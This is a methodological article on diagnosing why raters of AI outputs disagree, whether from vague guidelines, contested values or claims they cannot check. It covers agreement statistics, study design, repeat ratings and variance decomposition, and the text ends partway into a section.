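# Diagnosing vague, contested and unverifiable judgements from the way raters disagree

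## Why raters disagree, and why one agreement score cannot show the cause

People who build AI systems need raters to judge which outputs are good. A rater reads a chatbot's reply, consults a written guideline and records whether the reply is safe or unsafe, right or wrong, or better or worse than another reply. The reply being judged, usually together with its prompt, is called the item. A rater may be a person, but many raters today are language models.

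*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes several points at which these verdicts enter a model's development. Developers label examples for a model to learn from, turn ratings into a reward (a number that training pushes the model to raise), and score models against raters' decisions. This can take a lot of work. For DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, 123 people each judged 350 conversations, giving 43,050 ratings.

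Raters often disagree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two raters judging the same contest made the same pick 72.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) matched the original labels of a preference dataset 59% of the time. Language models agree somewhat more often, but when Oesterling and colleagues had five of them label the same chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, every pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of the replies.

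The usual response to disagreement is to take a majority vote. Except in a tie, this produces a label, but it discards the reason for the split, and the remedy depends on that reason. If the rule is unclear, it needs rewriting. If the raters hold different values, someone has to decide whose values should count. If the raters have no way to check whether a reply is true, rewriting the rule will not help.

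### Vagueness, contestedness and unverifiability

Suppose a guideline forbids "offensive language", and a user asks a chatbot where a certain ethnic slur came from. The reply quotes the slur and explains its history. One rater marks a violation because the reply contains the slur. Another thinks the rule is about abuse and marks none. Oesterling and colleagues illustrate an ambiguous policy with this same gap, a rule that doesn't say whether it covers quotation for educational purposes. The two raters may have identical views about slurs. They disagree because the guideline is vague, meaning that it leaves open how it applies to the item, and each rater reads it differently.

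Suppose a user who lives where assisted dying is legal asks a chatbot how to apply for it, and the chatbot lists the steps. Under the guideline, raters judge whether a chatbot ought to give an adult this help on request. Raters who think assisted dying is gravely wrong say no, and raters who think it is a right say yes. This is an example of contestedness, in which raters understand the question the same way but answer it differently because their values or standpoints differ.

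A third reply states confidently that two named medicines are safe to take together. The guideline requires raters to judge whether the reply is correct, which is a clear criterion and doesn't depend on anyone's values. A pharmacist with a database of drug interactions could check the answer quickly, but the raters have no medical training and only three minutes per item, so some trust the confident tone and others don't. This is unverifiability, which means that a correct answer exists but these raters cannot reliably establish it with the knowledge, time and tools they have. The same item may be verifiable for other raters or under other working conditions.

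Two other sources of disagreement, missing context and damaged items, are easy to mistake for these. If the reply reads "Yes, you can take another one now" and the earlier conversation is gone, somebody has to restore the missing text, because neither a better rule nor a better doctor can make up for it. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, Li, Good and Su (2015) found a damaged item, a medical sentence in which the highlighting marked "cyclooxygenase" as the drug, when the drugs in question were cyclooxygenase inhibitors. Experts and lay raters judged it differently.

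The other is plain error, where the rater had everything needed to answer correctly but still got it wrong. Some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful, although the task asked only about the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as an operational failure and recommend clearer task instructions and better training and quality control.

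Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and pluralism (their terms for roughly vagueness and contestedness) often blur, since clarifying a rule requires value choices. A rule that asks outputs to encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and every way of sharpening it will favour somebody's idea of brotherhood. Their paper also gives different explanations for two similar disagreements. Some raters marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and the paper attributes this to policy ambiguity. In a comparison of demographic groups, Millennial raters objected when a chatbot changed the subject with a user who believed in a flat Earth, while older raters were more inclined to accept it, and the paper attributes this to value pluralism. Both explanations may be right, but the analysis used labels that raters had already given,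 and nobody rewrote the rule on changing the subject to see whether the objections would go away.

### What the usual measures capture

The simplest measure for a single item is pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of raters who gave different labels. If n raters judge an item and n_j of them choose label j, then

D = 1 − Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / n(n − 1)

A second measure, entropy, describes how evenly the labels spread. With p_j for the share of raters who chose label j,

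H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

Entropy is zero when everybody agrees. With two labels it reaches its maximum of one bit at an even split.

If ten raters split 6 to 4 between two labels, 6 × 4 = 24 of their 45 pairs differ, so D = 24/45, or 0.53. The entropy is 0.97 bits. Both values are close to the maximum for ten raters and two labels, which is 0.56 and 1 bit at a 5–5 split.

Raters can split six to four over different things. Six might mark the quoted slur as a violation, think the chatbot should not explain assisted dying, or believe the reply about the two medicines. D and H are the same in each case because both are calculated from the counts alone.

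For a whole collection of items, researchers usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these coefficients, gives Krippendorff's alpha as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between raters on the same items, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

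Alpha can fall even when raters disagree no more than before. Suppose ten raters label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. They are unanimous on 80, labelling 40 safe and 40 unsafe, and split 6 to 4 on the other 20, with the majority choosing safe for half of them and unsafe for the other half. Observed disagreement (D_o) is 0.2 × 0.53, or 0.107, and the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) is 0.50, so alpha is 0.79. If the raters instead labelled all 80 unanimous replies safe and split on the other 20 as before, D_o would stay the same. But unsafe labels would be rarer, so D_e would fall to 0.18 and alpha to 0.41.

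This happens with real ratings too. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, raters answered yes to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time, and kappa for that question was 0.411. Kappa, an older coefficient related to alpha, is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846 on the same answers.

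Adding raters makes the average grade more stable but doesn't show why the raters disagree. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for single grades on a five-point scale, below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable. For the average grade of a panel, a related reliability coefficient is 0.802, which counts as good. Averaging reduces the effect of random slips, but on a contested question a stable average mostly reflects who was on the panel. A panel with a different mix of values could produce a different average that is just as stable.

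High agreement does not rule out a problem either. James separates reliability, which is consistency among raters, from validity, which is whether they measure the right thing, and warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Unverifiability is especially hard to detect from agreement, because all ten raters may accept the false reply about the medicines if it is fluent enough. Pairwise disagreement and entropy would then both be 0, even though the raters could not check the answer.

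Alpha is still worth computing as a measure of consistency. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with ratings in education, acknowledges that low reliability may come from noise, an ambiguous construct or differences among raters. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) say that alpha and kappa conflate ambiguity with unreliability. Telling the causes apart requires changing the rating conditions or learning more about the raters.

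### What each cause predicts

If the three difficulties are distinct, an analyst's interventions should affect them differently. The table shows the expected pattern for an item on which raters disagree. A reference answer is one established independently of the raters under study.

| Cause of the split | After a clearer guideline | Across values or groups | With expertise, time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
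| Vagueness | shrinks | no lasting pattern | little change |
| Contestedness | persists | follows them | persists |
| Unverifiability | little change | no lasting pattern | shrinks, towards the reference answer |

Each of these predictions can fail. If the analyst adds a sentence to the guideline saying that quotation for educational purposes is allowed, and the raters understand it but still split 6 to 4 over the quoted slur, then the gap in the rule did not cause the split. A fall in disagreement is harder to interpret, because a guideline can end a dispute by dictating the answer. Raters who are told to approve all lawful information about assisted dying will approve it even though their values still differ.

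A contested item should divide raters along lines that existed before they saw it. In the purest case, the six who object to the reply on assisted dying share a conviction that the other four lack. All 24 pairs that disagree then consist of one rater from each camp, and raters within a camp agree. A split unrelated to any value or group the analyst has measured is only weak evidence against contestedness, since the analyst may have measured the wrong traits. A split that vanishes when somebody explains what the question means is stronger evidence against it, provided the explanation did not also reveal the answer. A split between groups can also wrongly suggest that an item is contested, because two groups may read an unclear word differently without differing in their values.

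For the two medicines, people with the right training and sources should come to agree, and their answer should match the reference answer. Both conditions matter because experts can agree on a wrong answer. A case from mental health shows that this prediction can fail. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reach reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate. If disagreement over such replies came from a lack of expertise, the psychiatrists should have converged. The paper describes their disagreement as normative and traces it to the different frameworks they work from, so it is much closer to contestedness.

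*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ratings of online toxicity, makes a coarser version of these predictions. It distinguishes reducible disagreement, which falls as raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which remains. This distinction separates the case of the two medicines from assisted dying, but not from the reply with its conversation cut off, because both are reducible. To tell these reducible cases apart, an analyst has to supply the missing text and the expertise in separate steps and see which of them reduces the disagreement.

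### How disagreement came to count as information

Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text, long treated disagreement as a defect. They took high agreement between raters as proof of a good "gold standard", the set of correct answers used to train and test a program. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against this practice in *Truth Is a Lie*, mainly using medical sentences in which raters had to say what relation the sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence plainly called antibiotics a treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". When another sentence described antibiotics running short in the Second World War and DDT being used against the insects that carry typhus, raters split between "treats" and "prevents". Aroyo and Welty concluded that this disagreement measured how unclear the sentence was. They called the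 approach crowd truth, and CrowdTruth became the name of a research programme.

They were also sceptical of the two obvious remedies, detailed guidelines and expert raters. They argued that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without raising quality. One set told raters to treat geographical relations as static, which meant marking a woman as located in the capital when the sentence said she had got away from it. Their experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences.

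Li and colleagues found some independent support the same year for the claim that such splits carry information. They took 60 sentences from an existing expert-made gold standard and gave each to ten paid lay raters. The crowd's agreement score averaged 92% on sentences where all three of the original experts had agreed, and 50% where only two had. The sample is small, but experts and lay raters had trouble with the same sentences, which random carelessness would be unlikely to produce. The shared difficulty still had several sources. When Li and colleagues read the sentences on which crowd and experts differed, they found a case the guideline did not cover, the mislabelled cyclooxygenase, and a few answers where the experts seemed to be wrong.

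Aroyo and Welty organised the sources of disagreement using a triangle from the theory of meaning, with a sign, an interpreter and a referent at its corners. In their task, the sign was the sentence, the interpreter was the rater, and the referent was the set of relations raters could choose as labels. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) renamed it the triangle of disagreement and stressed that a problem at one corner affects the others. An unclear sentence, for example, makes careful raters look unreliable. The paper's quality scores for all three corners were built to allow for this. Later writers replaced the label set with the guideline. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) lists the three sources as the content of the item, the guideline and the behaviour of the rater. The change is small, because a guideline includes the definitions of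 the labels.

Perspectivism is a broader movement which holds that researchers should keep and analyse people's differing labels instead of merging them into one answer. Xu and Jurgens trace it from Aroyo and Welty to Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, who formalised it in 2023. Basile and colleagues had argued in 2021 that evaluation should take disagreement into account, and James cites Plank (2022) for the point that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity or diversity of interpretation rather than bad data. *PluriHarms* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Frenda and colleagues, among others, in summarising the position that disagreement reflects rater diversity, task ambiguity and context, and that researchers should preserve and model it.

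The literature on rater disagreement is now large. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) counts Association for Computational Linguistics papers with "perspective" or "perspectives" in the title or abstract, and finds 17 in 2015, 150 in 2020 and 624 in 2025, though this is a rough gauge because the word has other uses. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers and argue that statistical models treat cultural pluralism as random error. Xu and Jurgens, who cover more than 110 papers, note that most methods model differences among raters, while few model the item or the task. Much of this work therefore starts by assuming where the disagreement comes from.

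The triangle places vagueness at the guideline corner and contestedness at the rater corner. The item corner covers missing context, damaged text and sentences that are ambiguous in themselves. Unverifiability has no separate place and depends on the item, what the raters know and what they can look up. Jayaweera and Dorr put background knowledge at the rater corner with beliefs and attention, so a rater who cannot check a drug interaction is grouped with one who has a moral objection and one who was not concentrating. The nearest category in Xu and Jurgens's scheme, epistemic uncertainty, is a property of the data. Oesterling and colleagues do not list unverifiability among their sources of disagreement.

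Aroyo and Welty's omission follows from their theory. They hold that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus, which leaves little room for a correct answer that a whole crowd misses. This position is more reasonable for their own task, which asked what a sentence expresses, because an ordinary reader is a fair authority on that. Their medical experts even did worse on one sentence about haemophilia, because they marked a causal relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state. But judging whether two medicines are safe together requires the kind of outside knowledge that misled those experts, and an ordinary rater lacks it.

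## Collecting ratings that can separate the causes

Before rating starts, an analyst has to plan the comparisons that will separate the causes of disagreement. A project that only needs labels can show each item to a few raters once, under one guideline, and keep only their answers, but nobody can recover the missing comparisons from those answers later. For example, if no rater judged the assisted-dying reply a second time, the analyst can't work out how many of the objections were slips.

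| What to collect | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Ten or more raters for each item | Whether a minority dissents, and roughly how large it is |
| The same raters on many items, each with a code | Whether a few strict raters cause the splits, or the same people dissent together |
| A second rating of some items by the same rater | Chance and carelessness |
| Two versions of the guideline, assigned at random | Vagueness |
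| Raters' values as well as their demographics | Contestedness |
| Raters with different expertise, time and tools | Unverifiability |
| A "cannot tell" option | Guessing and missing context |
| Reference answers for some items | Unverifiability, including errors that all the raters share |

DICES already has one of these features, since all its raters judged the same conversations. When every item has a new set of raters, it is hard to tell whether a low rating comes from a harsh rater or a bad reply.

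Researchers should assign each rater to a version of the guideline at random. If the first hundred raters use the old version and the next hundred use the new one, the two groups may also differ in how much practice they have had, how tired they are or where the project recruited them. Each rater should see only one version, because raters who have read a clarification can't judge as if they hadn't.

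Demographics are a rough substitute for values. Two women of the same age from the same town may hold opposite views on assisted dying, so asking directly about the values at issue is better. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had raters reflect on their own standpoint while they worked. This produced information that fixed demographic categories miss, but it also led some raters to change their view and exposed them to emotional strain. To avoid influencing the ratings, a study should therefore ask about values after the rating, preferably in a separate session so that raters don't fit their stated values to the labels they have just given.

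Comparisons of rater expertise and guideline versions work best when combined. If pharmacists and lay raters each use both versions, the analyst can see whether disagreement disappears with expert knowledge, with a clearer rule, or only with both.

Without a "cannot tell" option, a rater who has no way to check the two medicines must guess, and the guess looks like an opinion. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), raters could choose "Indeterminate" for tweets that were unintelligible, in an unknown language or impossible to categorise with confidence. Because one label covers all these problems, the analyst can't tell which one the rater met. It is more useful to ask raters whether the rule doesn't cover the item, some of the text is missing, or they cannot check the claim. Some raters will use the option to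 skip hard items, so the form should still ask for a best guess. Raters who find several grades defensible can give a range, which is mainly useful for testing vagueness.

Reference answers are expensive, so most projects can afford them only for a subset of items. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a three-tier design. Every item gets an automated score, a random sample also gets two human labels, and a random part of that sample gets an adjudicated label, which someone settles after the first labels are in. Because the researchers know each item's chance of selection, they can correct for it.

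Suppose raters split on 100 items and are unanimous on 400. An expert checks 50 of the split items and finds the majority wrong on 15, then checks 40 of the unanimous ones and finds 4 wrong. Each checked split item stands for two items and each checked unanimous item for ten, so the estimate is 30 + 40 = 70 errors in 500, or 14%. More than half of these errors are on undisputed items, and a project that sent only disputed items to the expert would miss them. The expert should also answer before seeing the raters' labels, so that the reference answer is independent of them.

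### How many raters each item needs

Two raters are too few to show that a minority exists. If a share q of the population would dissent on an item, the chance that n randomly chosen raters all give the same answer is

(1 − q)ⁿ + qⁿ

| Raters | Look unanimous if 30% dissent | Look unanimous if 10% dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 12% |

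HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has two graders per case. If 30% of people would object to an item, two graders will still agree on it more often than not, making it look settled. Disagreement between the two graders also does little to distinguish a minority objection from an even split in opinion, since it happens 42% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

Ten raters will usually reveal a 30% minority, but they measure its size badly. About 15% of such panels contain one dissenter or none, and another 15% contain five or more. This imprecision matters in the later experiments, which compare versions of a guideline. If ten raters use each version and the true share of dissenters falls from 40% to 20%, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is also 20 percentage points. The analyst could easily miss the improvement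 on a single item, so it is better to pool many items that fall under the same rule. Comparing groups also requires enough raters in each group. A panel of ten with three religious members provides very little evidence about how religious people judge one item.

### Measuring chance and carelessness

People misread, misclick and change their minds, so some disagreement would remain even among raters with identical views. Asking the same rater again measures how much. Suppose every rater has a 0.9 probability of saying yes to an item. One rater asked twice gives different answers with probability

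2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Two raters asked once each also differ with probability 0.18. They disagree with each other no more often than each disagrees with their own answers when asked twice, so there is no need to suppose that they hold different views.

Suppose instead that 90% of people always say yes and 10% always say no. Two randomly chosen raters still differ 18% of the time, but a rater asked twice always gives the same answer, so all of the disagreement comes from differences between people.

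Real cases fall between these extremes. If rater i says yes with probability p_i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then two raters differ with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), while repeat disagreement is the average of 2p_i(1 − p_i). Subtracting one from the other gives

disagreement between raters − repeat disagreement = 2 Var(p_i)

where Var(p_i) is the variance of the raters' probabilities, a measure of how far they are spread out. The difference is zero when everybody has the same tendency. Only when it is above zero does the analyst have to explain why some raters lean towards yes more than others. The calculation assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first.

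In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) collected the ratings this comparison needs. They took 50 items from each of four language datasets, choosing items the original raters had often disagreed on. Sixteen paid raters in the United States labelled all of them, then labelled them again two weeks later. The table converts the agreement figures into disagreement and also shows the difference.

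| Task | Between raters | Same rater, two weeks later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points |

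Overall, repeat disagreement was about three-quarters as large as disagreement between raters. Attributing the whole 33% to differences of opinion would greatly overstate them. The largest difference was on whether one sentence follows from another, which people usually regard as more objective than whether a text is offensive.

These items were unusually disputed and only 16 raters labelled them, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary data. But even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so the inconsistency didn't come from one or two bad workers. All 16 had a 100% approval rate on the recruitment platform. An earlier hate-speech study over a similar interval also found that raters repeated about three-quarters of their labels.

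Few researchers check how well raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported it.

### Where the comparison misleads

Memory makes raters look more consistent than they are. If raters would otherwise disagree with themselves on 25% of repeated items, but remember and repeat 40% of their earlier answers, the analyst will observe only 15% disagreement. With 33% disagreement between raters, the portion that their own inconsistency doesn't seem to explain then grows from 8 points to 18. Many of the studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed repeated items within the same session, when raters are most likely to remember their answers. Two of the studies varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and consistency fell in both as the interval grew.

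A long gap between ratings is also a problem because raters learn, so a changed label may be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a project in which the same people labelled the same texts before and after a rating campaign, to study how their competence developed. Repeating a few items at several points in a campaign helps to separate steady learning from random slips.

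Unverifiable questions and vague rules can also make a rater inconsistent. If nobody can check the two medicines and everyone in effect tosses a coin, two raters will disagree half the time, and one rater asked twice will give different answers half the time. The difference between the two rates is zero, so a hasty analyst would blame all the disagreement on carelessness, when it arises because nobody can verify the answer. A vague rule can have the same effect if a rater thinks of quotation as an exception on Monday and forgets about it on Thursday.

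Repeating some easy items as well helps check whether raters change their answers through inattention. If they change 3% of their answers on easy items and 40% on replies about medicines, inattention is unlikely to explain the higher figure. The analyst then has reason to re-examine the items about medicines, though the comparison doesn't prove which difficulty the raters met.

Consistency doesn't prove that a question is contested either. A rater who always takes "offensive" to include quotation will give the same label every time, but their disagreement with other raters is still about what the rule means. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that stable disagreement points to subjective items and unstable disagreement to ambiguous or difficult ones. To test this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. These categories did not explain the agreement figures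 (p = 0.26). But the two researchers often disagreed about the categories themselves (kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 across the four tasks), so the test was unreliable and the proposal remains unconfirmed.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein drew related distinctions in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgement. Level noise is a difference in raters' averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, and strategy+business's *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

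Two people, Anna and Ben, grade chatbot replies out of ten. Anna's grades average 7 and Ben's average 5, a difference called level noise. Anna gives the reply on assisted dying a 2, well below her usual grade, while Ben gives it a 6. This looks like pattern noise, but if Anna gives the same reply a 6 the following week, her first grade may have been occasion noise. The analyst must have the same raters grade many items to see the difference in averages, and regrade some of them to tell a lasting reaction from a passing one.

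Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance, and that the rest is due to noise of these kinds. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to AI in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, which audits the human labels used to test whether machines have common sense.

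The word "noise" needs care with contested items, because some definitions include sincere disagreement. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise more narrowly, as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and that rater's real judgement. By this definition, a sincere moral objection to assisted dying is not noise. Kahneman and his co-authors would call it pattern noise, and a company that set out to reduce noise might train it away.

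### Breast pathology

Pathologists have provided some of the clearest evidence on repeat disagreement. Between 2011 and 2014, each of 115 pathologists from eight American states read slides from 60 breast biopsies. Three leading specialists had set the reference diagnoses by reading every slide independently, then discussing the cases on which they differed. The pathologists matched the reference in 96% of readings of invasive cancer but only 48% of readings of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

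Researchers also had 49 pathologists read the same 60 biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. For atypia, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the reference | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement with other pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 84% | 79% |
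| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

The 48% agreement with the reference measures accuracy, if the panel was right, while the 53% agreement with an earlier reading measures consistency. A pathologist who makes the same mistake twice is still consistent. The 53% is better compared with the 43% agreement between different pathologists. Pathologists disagreed with their own earlier readings nearly as often as they disagreed with each other (47% versus 57%).

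Carelessness is a poor explanation, because the same people reproduced 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer. Atypia lies on a continuum between benign and malignant tissue, and a slide near the boundary could make any pathologist hesitate. The 115 pathologists also received no standard definitions and saw only one slide per case. The split could come from a vague boundary or from too little evidence on the slide. Telling these causes apart would require a second group with written definitions and a third with more slides per case.

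Even an expert who wrote the categories may apply them differently later. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact" or "disruption". The reader did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the reader tended to start the same label one step earlier or later than before, which random inattention would not produce. One reader cannot show what people in general do, but the result is a reason to repeat the exact judgement under study, since a rater may be steady on one part of a task and unsteady on another.

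### Scheduling and fatigue

Working conditions can also create disagreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues had three students, all native Setswana speakers, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students' agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may mean they had stopped judging each tweet carefully. The later batches coincided with deadlines and the end of the university term.

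The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Neither the length of the tweet nor how fast the students worked made a noticeable difference.

Abdulmumin and colleagues infer that the same tweets would get much higher agreement under a better schedule, but nobody has rerun the task to find out, and the figures are correlations from three people. Kappa had already dropped to 0.80 for tweets labelled between one minute and one hour apart, and it's hard to see how fatigue or a changed standard could have so large an effect so quickly. The students couldn't see one another's labels, but if they sat in the same room they might have talked, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

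*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends rating conditions that a project can repeat across sessions and raters. In practice this means short sessions, a fixed period for each batch and a record of when each rating was made. Each rater should also get the items in a different random order. If everyone rates the assisted-dying replies at the end of a long week, the analyst will have trouble telling whether they disagree because the subject is contested or because they are tired.

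### Removing "bad" raters

Many projects try to improve their data by removing raters who often disagree with the majority. This can delete the disagreement the analyst wants to explain.

Suppose ten people rate 100 replies, 30 of which are about assisted dying. Seven raters approve of those 30 and three sincerely object, while all ten hold the same views on the other 70. Nine of the raters mistakenly give an answer that doesn't match their own view 5% of the time. The tenth, who is one of the seven, is careless and does so 20% of the time.

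| Raters | Match the majority | Change their answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Six careful raters who approve | about 95% | 9.5% |
| Three careful raters who object | about 68% | 9.5% |
| One careless rater who approves | about 80% | 32% |

A project that required 75% agreement with the majority would remove all three objectors and keep the careless rater. Disagreement over assisted dying would almost vanish, alpha would rise, and the data would appear to show that nobody objects.

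*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) notes that the more answers a question legitimately allows, the harder it is to detect a rater who isn't trying. More elaborate statistics don't protect a minority either. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, summarised in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. If the method assumes a single true answer about assisted dying, the three objectors will look systematically biased.

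Repeat disagreement is a fairer test because, in the example, it singles out the careless rater. ARTICLE, a method by Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, uses a language model to estimate the quality of raters' work from their self-consistency. But a person who marks every reply "safe" without reading it is completely consistent, so a project also needs some check items with obvious answers. Those answers must not depend on anyone's values, or the check will again filter out a viewpoint.

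Correcting individual ratings loses less information than removing raters. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. An average of 1.50 different labels per pair remained after raters reviewed their own work, and 1.28 remained after review by the others. A label that its own rater withdraws is probably a mistake, but one that other raters reject may be either a mistake or a minority reading that the rater would still defend.

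### Designing for a small budget

If the budget is tight, the number of items is the first thing to cut. Twenty raters, ten under each version of the guideline, can judge 100 items in 2,000 ratings. If each of them repeats 20 items two weeks later, the total is 2,400. With money for only 1,000 ratings, the same raters could judge 40 items and repeat ten. This would give less information about how common each problem is, but every comparison would still be possible. Spreading the 1,000 ratings over 500 items, with two raters each, would make it almost impossible to diagnose why raters disagree.

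The next thing to drop is any test that the subject makes unnecessary. A long questionnaire on moral values is unnecessary for a rule about whether a reply states the correct dose, and reference answers are of little use for a rule about whether a joke is in good taste. Repeats can also be limited to a mix of easy and disputed items. Rater codes, times and a "cannot tell" option are worth keeping because they add almost no expense.

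To save money, some projects will have to work in two stages, with ten raters judging every item under the original guideline and a second panel judging only the items that split the first. Some items will have split the first panel by chance, and a new panel will tend to agree more on them even if nothing has changed. Half of the second panel should therefore use the original guideline and half the revised one, so that the analyst can subtract the improvement that would have happened anyway.

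## Locating disagreement in items, raters and rules

Once the ratings are in, the analyst's first job is to find out where the labels vary. A variance decomposition does this by treating each label as a sum:

label = mean + item + rater + rule + remainder

A rule here is one criterion in the guideline, such as "the tone is respectful". For example, Anna grades chatbot replies out of ten in a project where the average grade is 6. Her grades average 1 point above that, grades under the tone rule average half a point above it, and grades for the reply on assisted dying average 1 point below it. Her predicted tone grade for that reply is therefore 6 + 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 6.5. She gives it a 2, so the remainder is −4.5.

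Each term has a spread across the whole project, and if the terms are unrelated to one another their variances add up:

σ²(label) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(rule) + σ²(remainder)

A part's share is its variance divided by the total.

The method comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and which is common in educational testing. The theory separates the object of measurement, the thing a researcher wants to score, from the facets, the conditions that may affect the score. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the object is the student, and the facets are the writing tasks and the raters. When people rate AI outputs, the object is usually the item, and the facets are the raters and the rules. It is then desirable for items to account for a large share of the variance in scores,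 because this means that raters see the same differences between outputs.

| Large share | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Raters see the same differences between replies | They all make the same mistake |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter than others | Some misread the scale, or judged worse replies |
| Rule | Some rules are easier to satisfy | Raters applied the rules to different replies |
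| Remainder | Raters react differently to particular replies, or answer partly by chance | The model has no term for something that all the raters noticed |

The remainder is the hardest part to interpret. Anna's −4.5 could mean that she objects to assisted dying, that she reads the tone rule unusually when the subject is death, or that she hit the wrong key. If each rater judges each item only once under each rule, no calculation can separate a lasting reaction to that item and rule from an accident. The same limit applies to much larger designs. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, but there is only one for each combination of conditions, so it has to treat the most complex interaction as error.

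No share proves a cause of disagreement, because the same cause can add to different shares. A rater who thinks "offensive" covers quotation will look strict and add to the rater share if the project has many quoted slurs, but will mostly add to the remainder if it has only a few. The same goes for a rater who morally objects to assisted dying, depending on how many items concern it. Raters who cannot check whether two medicines are safe together add to the remainder if they guess, but to the item share if they all believe the reply because it sounds confident.

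People may disagree about an item even when the item isn't at fault. In the study by Li and colleagues, one sentence that divided the experts and the crowd described dentists stopping an anticoagulant and starting heparin, which could lead to a blood clot. The sentence linked the clot to the combination, but the guideline didn't say how to label one drug of a pair. An item-level score would flag the sentence, although the gap was in the guideline.

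Shares of variance also depend on which items the analyst includes. If items, raters and the remainder have variances of 1, 1 and 2, the raters' share is 25%. Adding excellent and dreadful replies might raise the item variance to 5, and the raters' share would fall to 12.5% even though the raters still differed in strictness as much as before. Comparisons between projects should therefore use the variances as well as the percentages.

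### Variation in labels and variation in disagreement

A decomposition of labels shows why some labels are "yes" and others "no". An analyst needs a second analysis, with each item's disagreement as the outcome, to find out why raters agree on some items and not on others.

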